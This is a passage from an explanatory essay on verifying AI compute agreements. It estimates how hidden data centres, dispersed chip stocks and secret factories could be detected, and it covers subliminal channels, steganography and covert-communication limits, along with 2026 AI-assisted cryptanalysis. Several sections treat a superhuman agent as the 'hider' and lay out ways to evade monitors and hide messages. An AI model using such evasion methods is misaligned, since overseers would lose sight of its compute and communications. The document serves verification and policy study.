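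A superhuman seeker could detect smaller temperature differences with the same satellites by averaging many images, because the site stays in one place. If natural variation were 0.4°C and independent from one image to the next, the average of 100 images would vary by only 0.04°C, and a lasting warm spot of 0.1°C might stand out. The seeker would gain less than this in practice, because weather affects neighbouring days in similar ways, and river mouths and sandbanks can also produce lasting warm spots.

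If averaging let the seeker detect warming of 0.03°C, the hider could also respond by spreading out the heat. A 200-megawatt site spread over 300 metres, with its heat mixing through the full 35-metre depth, would warm the water by less than that in a current of 0.16 metres a second. Superhuman skill would improve detection most in calm water, where the hider is least able to respond.

### Listening for the transformers

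A site that receives alternating current from the shore needs transformers, which hum at twice the frequency of the mains, or 100 to 120 vibrations a second. Teague and colleagues estimate that the whole site would be about as loud as 127 to 147 decibels at one metre, and that a sensor could pick out the hum at about 75 decibels. The sound can therefore lose 52 to 72 decibels on the way. In shallow water, where the surface and the seabed confine the sound,

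loss ≈ 15 × log<sub>10</sub>(distance in metres)

This gives a range of about 3 to 60 kilometres. The authors prefer 5 to 20 kilometres, because the seabed absorbs more sound over long distances than the formula allows for. The estimate is rough, since the loudness could be off by 15 decibels in either direction, which would change the range by a factor of ten under this formula.

A state's territorial sea extends 22 kilometres from its coast, so a seeker would usually have to put its sensors inside it. The American network that tracked Soviet submarines would be little help, because it relies on a layer of deep water that carries sound over long distances. With the host's consent, however, the search would be manageable. A strip of sea 22 kilometres wide along 1,000 kilometres of coast would need about 280 sensors with a range of 5 kilometres, or 18 with a range of 20, before allowing for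 overlap. That is far fewer than the millions of magnetic sensors needed to cover an ocean, and a data centre can't move to avoid them.

Identifying the source of the hum would be harder than hearing it. Ships' generators, pumping stations and offshore platforms hum at similar frequencies. A single offshore wind turbine is louder than the highest estimate for the whole data centre, producing about 156 decibels across a wider range of frequencies. A hider could place its pods beside a wind farm and attribute the hum to the turbines. A small underwater drone could establish whether pods were there by imaging the seabed with sonar, but the host would probably notice the drone, so an agreement would have to allow such surveys.

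With better engineering, the hider could make its transformers 15 decibels quieter at little cost. That would cut the detection range to a tenth, and the seeker would need about 100 times as many sensors. The seeker could recover some of that range by listening for weeks, because the hum never stops. If the host allowed regular sonar surveys of the seabed, quieter transformers would no longer matter much.

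### Building and repairs

Seawater hides running pods, but factories must first make them and ships must install them. Only about 14 to 17 countries can build full-sized submarines, which need the same kind of pressure-resistant hull as the pods. Teague and colleagues assume that 20 to 30 shipyards could make the pods, and satellites can watch all of these shipyards.

The power cable would be just as conspicuous. About 60 ships worldwide lay undersea cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 can handle the heavy kind that a data centre needs. These ships normally broadcast their positions. If one switches off its transmitter, radar satellites can still detect it, and the missing broadcast is suspicious. Investigators already catch illegal fishing and sanctions violations this way.

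Ships would have to keep returning to an undersea data centre for repairs. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100 chips, unexpected faults interrupted the run 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. If faults rose in proportion to the number of chips, a site with 100,000 would have one every half hour. Servers in Project Natick failed only about an eighth as often as similar ones on land, probably because the pod contained dry nitrogen and no people. But dry nitrogen doesn't prevent faults in the optical links between machines, which technicians often fix by cleaning a fibre or plugging a part back in. The owner could install many spare links instead, but that would be very expensive and involve long delays.

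For these reasons, Teague and colleagues consider the seabed a less likely hiding place than a mine or an ordinary-looking industrial building. Trucks can supply a building on land without attracting attention, and technicians can walk in. Construction is much easier to disguise on land, although the completed site may be easier to detect than one under the sea.

This comparison depends heavily on present-day limits that superhuman agents could remove. Robots inside the pods could do the repairs, and training software could keep running despite broken links. Automated factories could make the pods far from any known shipyard. These changes would help the hider more than the seeker, because they would remove the surface activity that makes an underwater site easiest to find.

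The hider could also finish building before an agreement took effect, when nobody was yet looking for violations. Teague and colleagues note that a cable laid that early, or in the course of ordinary commercial work, would leave no distinctive sign. The seeker would do best to search old satellite images and shipping records for cable ships that stopped where no declared cable runs.

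## Spreading computing power over many small sites

A hider that cannot conceal one large data centre could divide the same chips among many small ones. Each small site looks more like an ordinary building, but the seeker gets more chances to find one. If every site must stay secret, dispersal helps only if shrinking the sites makes each one hard enough to find to offset the larger number of sites.

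### The arithmetic of dispersal

Suppose the hider splits its stock evenly over *N* sites, and the seeker finds each site with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that the seeker finds none of them is

(1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>

| Sites | Chance of finding each site | Chance of finding none | Average share of the stock still hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 10% | 10% |
| 100 | 1% | 37% | 99% |
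| 100 | 2.3% | 10% | 98% |
| 100 | 5% | 0.6% | 95% |

If each small site has a 1% chance of being detected, the hider is almost four times as likely to keep everything secret as it would be with one large site. At 5%, total secrecy is nearly impossible. The two arrangements are equally likely to stay secret at about 2.3%.

Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants a halt to the development of superintelligent AI, give a more realistic example in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. They imagine 100,000 H100 chips divided among 20 data centres. If the seeker had a 90% chance of finding a single site with all the chips, splitting them up would improve the chance of keeping every site hidden only if each small site had less than an 11% chance of discovery. Each would draw about 6 megawatts. Clymer's satellite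 classifier missed all four sites below 10 megawatts, so a search by satellite alone could well have less than an 11% chance of finding any given site.

A hider may care more about keeping its chips than about keeping the secret. If each of 100 sites has a 5% chance of being found, the seeker will almost certainly discover that the hider has cheated, but on average 95 sites will remain hidden. Spreading chips out is therefore much more attractive to a hider that expects the agreement to collapse and wants a reserve than to one that fears its rival's response to a proven breach.

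One find may be enough to prove a breach, but the accused party could explain away a small site more easily than a large one, by blaming a smuggler, a disobedient company or a clerical error. Suppose the seeker needs three finds before anyone believes that the sites belong to a plan. If it has a 5% chance of finding each site, it has an 88% chance of finding at least three. At 1%, it has a 63% chance of finding at least one but only an 8% chance of finding at least three.

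### When one find leads to another

Real sites are rarely independent. They may share suppliers and technicians, and they have to exchange data if they work on the same task. Suppose each site the seeker finds leads it to *c* others on average. If *c* is less than 1, and the network is large, one lucky find exposes a total of about

1 ÷ (1 − *c*)

sites. That is two sites if *c* is 0.5 and ten if it is 0.9. Once *c* exceeds 1, the trail can run through much of the network.

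A supplier's order book or a well-placed defector could expose every site at once. Suppose there are 100 sites, each with a 1% chance of being found separately. If the seeker also has a 20% chance of getting such a source, the chance that all the sites stay hidden drops from 37% to 29%. The average share of chips still hidden drops from 99% to 79%, so dispersal protects them much less.

But a shared feature can also protect the hider. Suppose all 100 sites use the same disguise, which has an even chance of defeating the seeker's methods completely. If it fails, the seeker has a 10% chance of finding each site. The average chance per site is still 5%, as in the last row of the table, but the chance that the seeker finds nothing rises from 0.6% to 50%. A seeker that assumes independence would take an empty search as strong evidence that no network exists, even though the disguise may have worked.

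Comparing vast numbers of records would probably help a superhuman seeker most in finding links between the sites. The hider could keep its sites separate, but sites with no contact cannot work together.

### AI training over distant sites

Chips that train an AI model together must exchange data often. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* explains that chips analyse a batch of data, slightly adjust the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), and send the adjustment to the other chips, several times a second. Long distances and slow connections delay every round. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that the simplest method would take about 5,000 years to train a model with 671 billion weights over ordinary home internet connections. Newer methods have groups of chips work separately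 for longer and exchange less data, and a published combination of these methods cuts the traffic about 100-fold.

Large companies already train models across several data centres, and *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) notes that some frontier models were trained this way. In April 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) announced that it had trained a model with 12 billion weights across four regions of the United States, using connections of 2 to 5 gigabits a second. In its tests on Gemma 4 models, the new method matched the performance of conventional training.

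These companies are not trying to hide. The DeepMind method also keeps a run going when some of its chips fail. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) reports simulations of 2.4 million chips in which dividing the chips into 16 independent groups raised the share of time spent on useful work from 40% to 86%. Electricity is another motive. In *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters*, Shilov (2026) reports that the largest clusters are outgrowing single data centres. In *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*, Epoch AI outlines a 10-gigawatt run over about a dozen sites but expects companies to build single sites of several gigawatts first.

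Each of those dozen sites would draw more than 800 megawatts, so nobody could overlook them. They complicate a search indirectly: as companies adopt this way of training, the software for it and heavy traffic between distant sites become common, so a seeker has more innocent activity to sort through.

Training over the public internet, on many small groups of chips, would be a greater problem for a seeker. At the end of 2025, the largest such projects used about a thousandth of the computation behind the largest conventional models. Epoch AI found that their computation was growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold at the frontier, and would catch up in about five and a half years if both rates held. It doubted that the projects would catch up, because small companies and volunteers are unlikely to gather enough chips. That reason applies less to a state or a superhuman agent,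 which may already own the chips.

Dispersal also wastes computation. In the experiments that Epoch AI cites, going from one group of chips to eight had the same effect as cutting the computation by a factor of 1.5. If each further eightfold increase has the same effect, a run needs about 2.5 times as much computation over 100 sites as at one site, and about six times as much over 10,000. Nobody has measured the loss with nearly that many sites, and better methods may reduce it. Scher and Thiergart expect a government determined to cheat to accept such losses, and give 30% as an example of an extra cost it could easily afford.

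Policy researchers have begun to treat this as a weakness in agreements that monitor only large sites. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls the assumption of large, identifiable data centres "increasingly fragile" and warns that frontier training could become physically undetectable within a decade. Rahman (2026) concludes in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* that dispersed training weakens rules based on site size, and recommends chip tracking and whistleblower protections.

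But a hidden reserve need not do any training. An agent could run a trained model at each site, and the copies might need to exchange little more than occasional messages. Distance would then cause almost no loss of efficiency, and much of the traffic that links one site to the next would disappear.

### What falling computing needs do to the search

Training a model of a given ability keeps taking less computation because researchers find better methods. Scher and Thiergart cite estimates that the computation needed falls by two-thirds each year, and that each year's chips do about 1.6 times as much work per watt as the year before. The table applies those rates to a task that initially needs 100,000 H100-equivalents, at one kilowatt each.

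| Years later | H100-equivalents needed | Power with the original chips | Power with the newest chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 100 MW | 100 MW |
| 1 | 33,000 | 33 MW | 21 MW |
| 2 | 11,000 | 11 MW | 4 MW |
| 3 | 3,700 | 3.7 MW | 0.9 MW |
| 4 | 1,200 | 1.2 MW | 0.2 MW |

A task that first required a conspicuous industrial site would fit into something like a supermarket three or four years later. Parties that want to prevent the task would therefore have to detect ever smaller sites. Denying the hider new chips slows the decline in the required site size but does not stop it (third column).

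These rates come from a period of unrestricted research, and an agreement might slow them. How much they matter also depends on why the parties want a cap. If they want to stop anyone from building a particular dangerous system, a fixed hidden stock becomes more dangerous every year as methods improve. If each mainly fears falling behind the other, better methods matter less, because they also make the much larger declared stocks more productive. Scher and Thiergart similarly argue that the AI developers with the most computing power may stay ahead as everyone becomes more efficient.

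### Counting chips where companies make them

Spreading chips over many sites changes how easily a seeker can find them, but it doesn't reduce how many exist. A seeker that records every chip at the factory and tracks where it goes will find the same number unaccounted for whether the hider puts them in one building or a thousand. Dispersed training is also less efficient, so a hider that spreads out needs more chips, and more will be missing from the count.

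Scher and Thiergart therefore recommend doing some of both, but favour tracking chips over searching for data centres. They doubt that anyone could reliably find a cluster of 5,000 chips. They add that a search would include many buildings with no AI chips, since AI used less than a fifth of the world's data centre power in the estimate they cite. Some of those buildings house classified government networks, which no state would willingly open to inspectors.

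Their other reason is that very few factories can make the chips. Fewer than 20 fabrication plants were necessary for AI chip production when they wrote. Koopmanschap and Barten describe how narrow the supply is at each stage:

- ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits.
- TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes almost all the advanced processors.
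- Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need.
- TSMC also dominates the advanced packaging that joins processors to memory, and no one else offers it at a comparable scale.

An advanced AI chip normally passes through all these stages, so inspectors can compare the counts at one stage with those at the next. They then have to check that the chips stay where their owners declared them. Inspectors could visit and leave cameras behind, which needs no new technology. A chip could instead prove its rough location by answering signals from servers around the world, since no answer can travel faster than light. This would replace most visits, but it requires chips that resist tampering much better than today's.

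Counting chips also has a detection threshold. A 1% error in counting the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 would leave about 200,000 unaccounted for. For chips sold before tracking began, a seeker that can't find small sites would have to rely on old sales records, interviews and informants.

### MIRI's reply to the charge that states would cheat

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty that relies on chip tracking. The treaty would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations and require approval for those between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>. The parties would find existing chips, move them into monitored buildings and track new ones from the factory. The treaty would also ban research that advances towards superintelligence.

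MIRI's researchers argue that a state that signed the draft treaty and then ran a secret project would need both chips and research, and that inspectors can restrict each separately. MIRI's *Summary* of the earlier report concedes that monitoring large data centres gives cheats a reason to spread out, so the treaty combines chip records with power data, short-notice inspections, intelligence work and whistleblowers. MIRI still expects some chips to go undetected. One of its researchers guesses that there would be between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents, and expects the number to shrink as hidden chips wear out and investigators find more.

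Waiting for hidden chips to wear out may not help much. If a tenth of them failed each year, about half would still work after seven years. In that time, better training methods could make each remaining chip far more useful, which is one reason MIRI also wants to restrict research.

The risk also varies greatly across the guessed range. At the same 10<sup>15</sup> useful operations a second each, and before any loss from dispersal, 500,000 H100-equivalents would reach the treaty's limit in about half an hour, while 10,000 would take 28 hours. Scher and colleagues deliberately set the limit low, so a run that passes it need not produce anything catastrophic. A run of 10<sup>27</sup> operations would take about three years with 10,000 H100-equivalents, but only about 23 days with 500,000. The number of chips alone could therefore stop a serious secret project only if the true leak was near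 the low end.

For the rest, MIRI relies on monitoring researchers and on the threat of force. It argues that a few hundred researchers are critical to frontier progress, so inspectors could keep track of them. Governments that believed superintelligence would kill everyone would also punish a cheat severely, if necessary by destroying its AI infrastructure.

Both parts of this reply are weaker between superhuman agents. MIRI acknowledges that verification would be harder once AI systems can do the research themselves, and a superhuman agent could do that research on the hidden chips. A threat to destroy infrastructure works best against sites whose location the seeker knows. If the reserve were spread over many sites, the seeker could threaten the declared stock and the few sites it had found, but it would have to expect a response from the sites it had not found.

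### Agents that build their own factories

Chip tracking works only while the supply chain stays narrow. Koopmanschap and Barten think frontier AI chips cannot be made in secret today because the factories are too large and complex, and they expect this to hold for the coming years. Scher and colleagues warn that the supply bottlenecks become more likely to loosen the longer an agreement is delayed. Scher and Thiergart suggest that superintelligent systems might find ways to make advanced chips without the existing supply chain, and they think it is probably futile to design checks for that situation now.

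The bottlenecks are partly knowledge and partly equipment. A superhuman agent might quickly work out what ASML and TSMC have learned over decades, but it would still need to build precise machines, purify materials and test the results. Its first secret factory would therefore probably need parts from suppliers that the seeker could watch. Koopmanschap and Barten recommend tracking chip-making equipment as well as chips for a similar reason. Watching suppliers would become less useful once an agent could make the equipment itself.

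A hider could also get around the bottlenecks by using simpler chips. As training needs less computation, chips from a smaller and less advanced factory could be enough. Koopmanschap and Barten expect such a factory to remain larger and easier to detect than a data centre that could break the same limit, so the search for data centres would still fail before the search for factories.

A secret factory is also more dangerous than a secret data centre of fixed size, because it keeps making more chips. If it makes *r* chips a year and the seeker has a chance *f* of finding it each year, it will make about *r* ÷ *f* chips on average before it is found. A factory making 20,000 H100-equivalents a year, with a 20% annual chance of discovery, would run for about five years on average and produce about 100,000. Doubling the chance of discovery would halve that total.

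If superhuman engineers could shrink chip-making to fit in an ordinary workshop, a hider could disperse its factories as it disperses its data centres, and the seeker could no longer count chips at a small number of sites. Two agents therefore have a reason to declare their factories and inspect each other's while chip-making still requires large plants.

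## Hidden messages and the strength of cryptography

Inspectors who want to monitor a factory between visits have to leave behind equipment that sends them reports. Gustavus Simmons, a mathematician at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, worked on such equipment for arms control treaties and realised that its reports could also carry hidden messages. He described the danger in *The Prisoners' Problem and the Subliminal Channel* (1983).

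### The prisoners' problem

Two accomplices in separate cells want to plan an escape. The warden carries their letters but insists on reading them, and he may try to forge one. He lets the prisoners sign their letters so that each can recognise a forgery, but he doesn't let them encrypt anything. They have to hide their plan in letters that the warden will find harmless.

The problem grew out of the arms talks of the late 1970s. The United States was considering moving about 100 missiles among about 1,000 silos, so that an attacker would not know which silos to hit. The Soviet Union would have needed to count the missiles without learning where they were. One idea was for sensors in the silos to report whether a missile was present, in messages that the Soviets could authenticate and the Americans could read. Simmons found that the authentication left room for a hidden message, which the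 Soviets could have used to learn which silos held missiles. Ten bits, or ten yes-or-no answers, would have been enough to identify one silo among 1,000, because 2<sup>10</sup> is 1,024.

The room for a hidden message comes from the signer's freedom of choice. Many signature schemes use a fresh random number each time, so one letter has many valid signatures. In a scheme that Taher ElGamal published in the mid-1980s, the signature on a message *m* is a pair of numbers:

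*r* = *g*<sup>*k*</sup> mod *p*

*s* = (*m* − *xr*) ÷ *k* mod (*p* − 1)

Here *p* and *g* are public, *x* is the signer's private key, *k* is the random number, and "mod" means the remainder after division. The warden can check the signature with a public key but cannot work out *k*. A receiver who knows *x* can turn the second equation round and recover it:

*k* = (*m* − *xr*) ÷ *s* mod (*p* − 1)

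If *p* = 23, *g* = 5, *x* = 6 and the harmless letter is *m* = 7, then choosing *k* = 3 gives the signature (10, 19) and choosing *k* = 5 gives (20, 17). Both signatures are valid, and the accomplices can agree beforehand what 3 and 5 mean. The warden could try every *k* with numbers this small, but real schemes use numbers hundreds of digits long. Simmons called this hidden route a subliminal channel. Whoever builds a sensor could easily use one, because they can keep a copy of the sensor's private key.

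The other side can close this channel by requiring a signature scheme in which each message has exactly one valid signature, or by supplying part of the random number. But a sender can still hide information in the timing of a report or in slight changes to a reading. A free choice among *N* equally acceptable options can carry log<sub>2</sub> *N* bits, so a fixed timetable and rounded readings reduce how much the sender can hide.

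### Measuring how innocent a message looks

Christian Cachin showed how to measure the success of steganography, which hides the fact that a message exists, in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography* (1998). Let *P*<sub>C</sub>(*x*) be the probability that innocent traffic contains the signal *x*, and *P*<sub>S</sub>(*x*) the probability when the traffic carries a hidden message. The distance between them is

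*D* = Σ *P*<sub>C</sub>(*x*) log<sub>2</sub> [*P*<sub>C</sub>(*x*) ÷ *P*<sub>S</sub>(*x*)]

where the sum covers every possible signal. If *D* is zero, the two kinds of traffic have identical statistics and the seeker can only guess. Otherwise, a seeker that never raises a false alarm must miss at least a share 2<sup>−*D*</sup> of the hidden messages.

Suppose the last digit of each sensor reading is normally 0 or 1 with equal probability, and a hidden message raises the share of ones to 51%.

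| Readings recorded | *D* | Smallest possible share of hidden messages missed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.03 | 98% |
| 10,000 | 2.9 | 14% |
| 100,000 | 29 | 1 in 500 million |

No seeker, however intelligent, can beat the last column, because the limit comes from the data, not the method of analysis. A seeker may well do worse. The table also shows that a small, constant bias is dangerous for the hider, because every reading adds a little evidence and the seeker can keep recording.

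If the innocent digits are perfectly random, a hider can reduce *D* to zero by replacing them with a message encrypted so well that it is perfectly random too. But most real traffic has patterns, and the hider has to reproduce all the patterns that the seeker knows about.

### Steganography from one-way functions

In *Provably Secure Steganography* (2002), Nicholas Hopper, John Langford and Luis von Ahn showed how to hide messages without describing those patterns. The two accomplices share a secret key, which selects a function that assigns a 0 or a 1 to any innocent message. The assignments look random to anyone without the key. To send a 1, the sender draws innocent messages from the usual source until one has the value 1, and sends that one. With at most two draws, the sender gets the right value three times in four. With at most ten, the sender fails about once in a thousand times, and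 an error-correcting code can repair those failures.

Everything the seeker reads then comes from the innocent source. Only the selection carries information, and the seeker can't recognise a selection without the key.

The scheme depends on the hard-to-reverse calculations behind most encryption, which are known as one-way functions. If they exist, so do keyed functions that imitate coin-tossing. Hopper and colleagues also proved the converse. A method that securely hides messages longer than the key also keeps their contents secret, and that is impossible without one-way functions. The two therefore stand or fall together, at least under the conditions of the proof:

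- The sender can draw innocent messages with the right probabilities, given everything sent so far.
- Those messages vary enough to leave a real choice.
- The accomplices agreed on a key beforehand.
- The seeker reads the traffic but does not change it.
- The seeker has a large but limited amount of computing time.

The condition about drawing innocent messages looks the most fragile against a superhuman seeker, because it is a claim about the world. A seeker with stronger statistical skills may know the innocent traffic better than the hider does. If the hider's source differs even slightly from the real one, the proof no longer applies. A seeker that is allowed to rewrite the traffic, by rounding numbers or putting text into a standard form, can also destroy a hidden message without detecting it.

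The scheme is also slow. Putting ℓ bits into one message takes about 2<sup>ℓ</sup> draws, which is about 1,000 for ten bits and a trillion for forty. A hider with an exact mathematical description of the innocent traffic can do better, but then it loses the advantage of not needing one.

### The square-root law

If a radio band or a cable is supposed to be silent, the hider has no innocent traffic to imitate and can only bury its signal in the noise. Boulat Bash, Dennis Goeckel and Don Towsley showed in *Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels* (2013) that the number of bits the hider can send reliably without detection over *n* uses of such a channel grows only in proportion to √*n*. If the hider tries to send more than that, as *n* grows either the seeker almost certainly detects the signal or the receiver cannot read it reliably.

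Let ρ be the power of the hidden signal divided by the power of the noise. When ρ is small, the seeker's evidence over *n* uses of the channel is about *n*ρ²/4, while the receiver's information is about *n*ρ/2, both in nats (one bit is about 0.69 nats). To keep the evidence constant as *n* grows, the hider has to reduce ρ in proportion to 1/√*n*. The information therefore grows in proportion to *n* × 1/√*n*, or √*n*.

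The exact number of bits the hider can send depends on how much risk of detection it accepts. Suppose the seeker and the receiver pick up the signal equally well, and the hider wants the seeker's rates of false alarms and missed signals to add up to at least 90%, where guessing gives 100%. By the formulas, the hider can then send about 0.2 × √*n* bits.

| Uses of the channel | √*n* | Bits at this level of risk | Roughly equal to |
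|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1,000 | 200 | 25 letters |
| 1 trillion | 1 million | 200,000 | A 4,000-word article |

Under the square-root law, a million times as many uses of a channel carry only a thousand times as much hidden information. That can still be enough for a short message. The Earth's surface measures about 5 × 10<sup>14</sup> square metres, so 49 bits are enough to locate any one of them, and sending those bits at this level of risk would take about 60,000 uses. An AI model with 671 billion weights, at eight bits per weight, contains about 5.4 trillion bits. Sending it would take about 22 million years, even at a trillion uses a second.

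The square root law still applies when either side has better equipment. In *Quantum-secure covert communication on bosonic channels* (2015), Bash and colleagues extended it to signals made of light and to a seeker that can perform any measurement quantum mechanics allows. The law holds as long as the channel has some noise that the seeker can't control, such as thermal radiation.

The square-root law applies only if the seeker knows how strong the noise should be. If the seeker is unsure, the hider may be able to raise the noise slightly and send an amount proportional to *n*. Hopper and colleagues' scheme similarly avoids the law because the sender replaces innocent traffic with traffic that has the same statistics, and so adds nothing. The law is therefore a tight limit on a quiet, well-measured channel and a much looser one on a busy or poorly understood channel.

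### Secrecy with and without unproved assumptions

The one-time pad is an encryption method that no amount of intelligence or computing power can break. The sender and receiver share a pad, a string of random bits as long as the message. The sender flips the message's bits wherever the pad has a 1. If the message is 1011 and the pad is 0110, the seeker sees 1101. Each of the 16 possible four-bit messages would produce 1101 with exactly one pad. All the pads are equally likely, so the seeker learns nothing about the message except its length.

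Claude Shannon proved in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949) that perfect secrecy is possible, but that it requires at least as many bits of key as of message, and the parties can use each bit of key only once. A courier with a one-terabyte drive can supply enough key for one terabyte of messages. In the 1940s the Soviet Union issued some one-time pads twice, which let American codebreakers read part of the traffic.

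A hider with a dispersed stock can protect the list of its hidden sites in a similar way with secret sharing, which Adi Shamir published in 1979. It could divide the list into ten shares so that any six reveal it and any five reveal nothing, again without relying on an unproved assumption. A seeker could still find the sites themselves, though.

Nearly all other cryptography relies on unproven assumptions. Public-key encryption, which lets two parties communicate in secret without first sharing a key, depends on the difficulty of problems such as finding the prime factors of a large number. Nobody has proved that these problems are hard, or even that one-way functions exist. *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* (Pimpale, 2026) warns that AI-driven mathematics might break public-key encryption because its assumptions are shaky. Public-key encryption needs more than a one-way function, because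 the receiver must be able to reverse a calculation that nobody else can feasibly reverse. It could therefore fail while ordinary shared-key encryption survives.

A proof that one-way functions exist would also settle P versus NP, the question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose answers it can quickly check. If it can, P equals NP and one-way functions don't exist. But a proof that P differs from NP wouldn't prove that one-way functions exist, because it would show only that some problems are hard in some cases. Cryptography needs problems that are hard in nearly every case, and a way to generate them along with their answers.

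Two results from the autumn of 2026 bear on these beliefs, and they point in opposite directions. In October, AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a 1999 conjecture that the time needed to solve a standard logic puzzle called 3-SAT must grow exponentially with the number of variables. Voss (2026) reports in *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture* that Anthropic's method is faster than trial and error only for puzzles with more than 10<sup>10,000</sup> variables. The observable universe has about 10<sup>80</sup> atoms, so the method threatens no cipher, but it shows that a widely used assumption about hardness can be false. One-way functions could still exist, because the time could grow more slowly than an exponential and still be impractically long.

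On 23 November both companies released proofs that VP differs from VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P versus NP. Researchers had treated the algebraic problem as a warm-up for P versus NP since the late 1970s, according to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. He writes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) that the October result had lowered his confidence that P differs from NP from 97% to 95%, and that the new proofs raised it to 96%. Zhang (2026) reports in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* that Varun Kanade of Oxford thinks P versus NP still needs new methods. That problem and the existence of one-way functions were both open when Aaronson wrote.

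Rumours were already circulating that AI companies were withholding more dangerous results. Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, warned that a solution of P versus NP would endanger everything from bank transactions to nuclear secrets. That is true only of a practical method showing that P equals NP, because a proof that they differ would not expose any secrets.

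### What AI systems broke in 2026

Before the rumours, researchers using Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model found two attacks, which the company's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described on 28 July. One significantly weakened HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. The other was a new attack on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher in which both parties hold the same key. AES scrambles data in repeated rounds, and cryptographers attack versions with fewer rounds to gauge the full cipher's safety margin. Neither attack affected a system in use.

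Outsiders could check the HAWK attack more easily than the AES result. As *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, points out, the HAWK attack takes a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme, so anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers the keys. The AES result sped up an attack that nobody can run in full, so checking it requires a formal proof and an expert to confirm that the proof's theorem is the right one.

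In late November Anthropic published further results on lattices, the grids of points in many dimensions that underlie much of post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to withstand quantum computers. A more serious warning followed on 2 December, when American security agencies announced that several AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that the agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat. But the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, told operators of the government's most sensitive networks to speed up their move to post-quantum methods and to remove several unapproved methods, including some widely used to protect websites.

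Paoletto notes in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* that the NSA did not name the affected systems. In a joint statement on 5 December, published by Anthropic (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI said their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They lie in the underlying mathematics, so a software update that kept the same mathematics would not remove them. They do not affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the American standards institute, which rely on different mathematics. NIST (2026) had said two days earlier that it remained confident in those standards after assessing Anthropic's published research.

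| Target | What the AI-assisted work achieved | What remained standing |
|---|---|---|
| HAWK signatures | Serious weakening | Systems in use |
| AES with fewer rounds | A new attack | Systems in use |
| Some structured lattices | A quantum attack needing astronomical resources | Lattices without that structure; known attacks by ordinary computers did not improve |
| Undisclosed cryptography protecting the internet | Mathematical weaknesses, details secret | NIST's post-quantum standards |

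The advice to switch to post-quantum methods suggests but does not prove that the secret findings concern older public-key systems, since the new standards mainly replace those. Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, reports that outside experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. But evidence of a break would probably stay secret too, so its absence is not very reassuring.

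*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the companies had not cracked encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The government had asked them to pause the work, partly for fear that China would steal it, but VandeHei could not establish whether all of them had. The joint statement announced tighter security and new safeguards but no pause. Two days later, *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026) cited a Reuters report that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused. The NSA was considering whether to require security clearances for such research and a first look at the findings, according to two people familiar with the matter cited in Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026).

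Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, wants discoveries handled carefully but opposes slowing the research. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026), she argues that nobody can keep mathematical discoveries inside one country or a few laboratories, and that people come to trust ciphers that survive attack. She also thinks designers should choose key sizes with AI-assisted attacks in mind. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but the joint statement also argues for testing. The year's events support part of her argument, because two companies separately found weaknesses within months, so a third party could probably find them too.

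### How the assumptions would fare against a superhuman agent

If the seeker has no mathematical shortcut, the hider wins easily. A 256-bit key has about 10<sup>77</sup> possible values. A machine that tried 10<sup>30</sup> of them every second would need about 10<sup>39</sup> years on average to find the right one. Each extra bit doubles the seeker's work and adds almost nothing to the hider's, so greater computing power on both sides helps the hider.

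A shortcut for breaking the cipher would reverse this. If one exists, skill affects only who finds it first. The discoverer would have a strong reason to keep it secret, because a rival that learned of it would stop using the cipher. The shortcut may be a hidden reserve that cannot be counted toward any cap, since it fits in a short document and leaves almost no physical trace.

The hider can reduce the risk by encrypting its data twice, using unrelated methods and separate keys, so that a seeker has to break both. It can also save its one-time pads for the few messages that matter most. But it cannot add protection to messages it has already sent, and a seeker that records encrypted traffic today can read it years later if it finds a shortcut. A hider that relies on ordinary encryption is therefore betting that the seeker won't find one for as long as exposure would hurt the hider. Hidden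 messages carry the same risk. If the keyed function in Hopper and colleagues' scheme ever fails, a seeker could discover that its old recordings contain hidden messages.

If one-way functions did not exist, the seeker would gain only a partial advantage. The hider could still use one-time pads and secret sharing, and the seeker would lose digital signatures, which are a convenient way to prove that a monitoring report came from its own sensor and that the host had not altered it. Most zero-knowledge proofs, which convince a checker that a statement is true without revealing anything else, would also fail.

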